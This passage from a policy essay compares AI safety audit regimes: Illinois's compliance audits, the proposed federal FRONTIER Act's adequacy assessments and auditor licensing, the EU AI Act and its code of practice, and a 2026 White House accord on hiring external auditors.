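There is a decent case for starting with compliance audits. Two auditors are much more likely to agree on whether a company ran the tests it promised than on whether those tests were sufficient. Compliance audits also make it riskier for a company to make impressive promises and quietly ignore them. And a state that required adequacy audits before anyone had defined adequacy would leave a large policy decision to private firms. But a clean compliance audit is not a reason for customers to call a model safe, and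 developers will be tempted to advertise it as if it were one.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal would require both kinds of audit. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to have a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, but the audit would check only whether they follow their own frameworks. The very largest developers would also need continuous assessment of whether their safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months. An independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the U.S. Department of Commerce, would carry out this assessment.

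The bill measures a developer's size over three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, while a "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Because both conditions must hold, a start-up that had raised and spent $30 billion but sold almost nothing would escape the adequacy assessment, and perhaps the compliance audit too, however dangerous its model was. Commerce could raise these thresholds, and the one for computing, but not lower them. Barring it from lowering them seems a mistake, since developers may learn to build dangerous models more cheaply.

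| | Illinois law | FRONTIER Act's adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor decides | Whether the developer did what it had to do and said it would do | Whether its safeguards are good enough |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| What the auditor may examine | Materials | Materials, records, staff and systems |
| What officials receive | A redacted report | The full report, at the same time as the developer |
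| Who approves auditors | Nobody | The Department of Commerce |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation, for each day it continues |

The most valuable of these differences may be that the government and the developer would receive the full report at the same time, so the developer would have no formal chance to soften a finding before officials read it. The developer could still redact the public version, but if federal officials or participating state attorneys general thought it had removed too much, Commerce would have to review the redactions within 30 days. The auditor would also have to describe any material limit on its access.

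The more frequent reports would also help. In the earlier example of unannounced changes, a six-monthly audit would be out of date 37% of the time, compared with 57% for a yearly one. If the IVO determined that an earlier reassurance no longer held, it would have seven days to send a new report. Commerce could order an extra assessment after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model.

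#### How safe is adequate?

Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, weighing each by its likelihood and size. This gives the auditor a question to answer, but it is a strange safety standard. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion of benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 5%. A developer with a 4% risk would pass, even if a cheap filter could reduce the risk to 1%.

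The people who benefit also may not be the ones who bear the risk. Aviation regulators don't let an airline run a 4% risk of a crash, however much its passengers value their trips. Under a better test, the auditor would also check whether the developer has taken every reasonably affordable precaution. Otherwise, the auditor would have to estimate the total benefits of a new technology, which expertise in breaking safeguards doesn't prepare them to do.

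#### What happens after a bad report

The developer would have 14 days to tell the auditor what it planned to do about each recommendation, and the auditor would then have a week to say whether the plan was good enough. Both the findings and this opinion would go to Commerce. But the bill as introduced sets no penalty for refusing to carry out a recommendation, so unless later regulations added one, a developer could refuse as long as it explained its disagreement on time.

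An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. Breaking such an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could mean up to ten years in prison. This gives force to the auditor's worst findings, but most findings are likely to be problems that fall short of an emergency.

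### Where the bill stands

The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill went first to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026), and it has not become law.

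In mid-September the committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, would not commit to a date for a vote and said it might not come until 2027, according to *No AI regulation until next year* (Mark, 2026). *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) makes the stronger claim that Guthrie had declared the bill would no longer advance. In the Senate, Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

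By late November, Obernolte and Trahan had released a revised outline. Faisal reports that it adds corrective orders for developers that leave serious risks unaddressed, which would cover cases where an audit finds problems but there is no emergency. No version has reached a vote of the full House. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, and Faisal expects its committee leaders to favour stronger oversight, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature.

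Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in September that the company backed parts of the bill, including independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time OpenAI has supported a federal audit requirement. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at the pro-audit institute AVERI, called the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, while asking for improvements.

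Purser had been more worried about a draft from June, which would have stopped states from regulating some aspects of AI for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The July bill's ban is narrower, but it expressly covers state requirements for third-party audits of catastrophic risk and would probably displace the main part of the Illinois law.

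Whether that would be a good exchange depends on the company. The very largest developers would still undergo a compliance audit, and would also undergo an adequacy assessment. But a developer with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent only $800 million on AI over three years would have to be audited under the Illinois law and not under the federal bill. The adequacy assessments could also begin as late as a year after Commerce had licensed an IVO with room for new clients. If Commerce licensed no IVOs, the assessments would never begin, and states could not require them instead.

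Illinois's law lets developers comply by meeting a federal standard instead, if that standard includes audits at least roughly as strict as the state's. Congress, in turn, could let states keep their audit laws until a federal system is working.

### Self-assessment and outside assessment in Europe

The EU's AI Act applies to many more products than the Illinois law does, but doesn't require an outside auditor for most of them. It classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, such as marking exams, assessing creditworthiness and choosing job applicants. Companies that supply systems for most of these uses assess their own compliance. This includes suppliers of hiring software, for which New York City requires an independent bias audit. Under the EU law, they must check much more than an impact ratio, including data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

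Some biometric systems, such as those that identify people from their faces, need approval from a "notified body", an outside assessor that a national authority has authorised. If the supplier fully applies the official technical standards, it can choose to assess the system itself instead. For AI in products that other safety laws regulate, such as medical devices and lifts, the assessment follows those laws, which often require a notified body.

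The hospital's software may not count as a medical device if it only shortens notes for the hospital's files. If the maker intends doctors to use its summaries when choosing treatments, it probably does count, and would then usually need outside assessment. The maker's description therefore affects whether anyone independent examines the software, much as New York employers' descriptions of their hiring tools determine whether the tools need an audit.

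In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply from that August, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will now apply from December 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay spares companies from assessing themselves against unfinished standards, but it leaves customers without even those self-assessments in the meantime. If the hospital's software is a medical device, existing medical-device law still applies to it.

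The EU's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models took effect earlier. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to test these models for severe risks themselves and to have qualified, independent outsiders test them too.

The code lets a developer skip outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it makes it easier for a developer that doesn't search very hard to avoid testing. Under the code, a developer that uses this exception should allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

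In this outside work, evaluators test a model, whereas Illinois requires an audit of a company. A regulator would want both, because they can find different problems. An evaluator under the code might discover that a model helps with biological weapons, which a compliance auditor in Illinois need not test for. But an evaluator with access only to the model would not see that the company had ignored its own release rules, which the Illinois auditor might discover. The European Commission's AI Office can also demand access to a model and test it, or appoint experts to do so, and these experts would not depend on the developer for their next contract.

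### A promise at the White House

American developers may have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. Lau and colleagues report that leading AI executives signed an accord on the safety of frontier models on 29 September 2026 with President Trump, who had dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax" earlier that month. Under the accord, six companies are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026.

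The accord's main advantage is speed. Congress had passed nothing, and early audits would show which methods work, what they cost and where developers and auditors disagree. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that missed the deadline would face embarrassment rather than a fine. It also commits companies only to hiring an auditor, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract in December for a narrow review by a friendly firm.

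Critics object that the accord does not set the standards auditors must meet. A two-week review of documents and a year-long examination of safeguards would both count as hiring an external auditor. Some of these critics sell audits and would profit from rules that sent clients to established firms like theirs, but their objection is correct, and anyone can check it without trusting them.

The Illinois law has a milder form of the same weakness. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start date gives people roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. The auditors hired under the accord could use that time to publish their methods and compare results. If they don't, the first few firms' practices may become the accepted standard by default.

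### Who checks the auditors?

Illinois does not license AI auditors and has no procedure for disqualifying bad ones. Its fines apply to developers, not auditors. The state relies on the developer to choose a competent firm, although a developer with something to hide would prefer an incompetent one.

The FRONTIER Act goes much further. To become an IVO, a firm would have to submit a plan to Commerce describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new technology. It would also have to prove its independence from the AI industry and report where its money comes from. Commerce would have to revoke the licence if the firm departed significantly from its plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete.

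A firm would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives auditors a good reason to report problems. It may also encourage them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make it hard for developers and officials to tell which warnings mattered.

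Commerce needs to look for inadequate audits before anything goes wrong, because waiting for disasters to reveal careless auditors could take decades. If an auditor wrongly approved five developers, each with a 1% chance of a catastrophe in a given year, it would take about 20 years on average for the first catastrophe to happen. The bill would let Commerce order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" an auditor's findings, which is close to Gujarat's backchecks. But it doesn't require any such checks, or say that a different firm has to do them.

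The bill protects a licensed auditor (IVO) from lawsuits over any catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, unless the auditor's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. An auditor would therefore not be liable for harm caused by its carelessness, or for property damage even if it had deliberately deceived others.

The practical reason for this immunity is that a small firm could not pay for a disaster that killed thousands of people, and might not find an insurer willing to cover one. Without some protection, perhaps only reckless firms would apply for a licence. But the bill goes further than this problem requires. Congress could make auditors liable for gross negligence up to a fixed amount, such as several times their fee, so that they would have something to lose without facing ruin.

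States have tried other ways to recognise auditors. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and would have given developers of certified systems some protection in lawsuits over injuries. That protection would have made developers want an audit without legally requiring one. It would also have given them a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, so the scheme would have depended on the attorney general removing lenient certifiers quickly. Virginia's HB 797 also uses the idea of independent verification organisations.

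California's AB 1405 proposed a simpler system, with a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct. A register costs little and would help a hospital find out who an auditor is and whether others have complained, but it would not show whether the auditor is competent. New York City's experience suggests that complaints are an unreliable way to discover bad audits.

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that would repeat some audits. This would address the weakness of both registers and licences, provided that the body has its own experts and doesn't rely on developers for money or permission. The FRONTIER Act would give Commerce some of these powers, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, would report each year on the number and independence of IVOs.

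None of these schemes requires an auditor to show how often it finds flaws. An applicant for a federal licence would describe its methods in detail, but the games with planted flaws suggest that impressive methods are a poor guide to results. Under its power to set licensing rules, Commerce could give each applicant several models, some sound and some with hidden flaws, and publish how many the applicant classified correctly. It could repeat the test with new flaws before renewing a licence. The hospital would then have some evidence about an auditor that didn't come from the auditor or its client.
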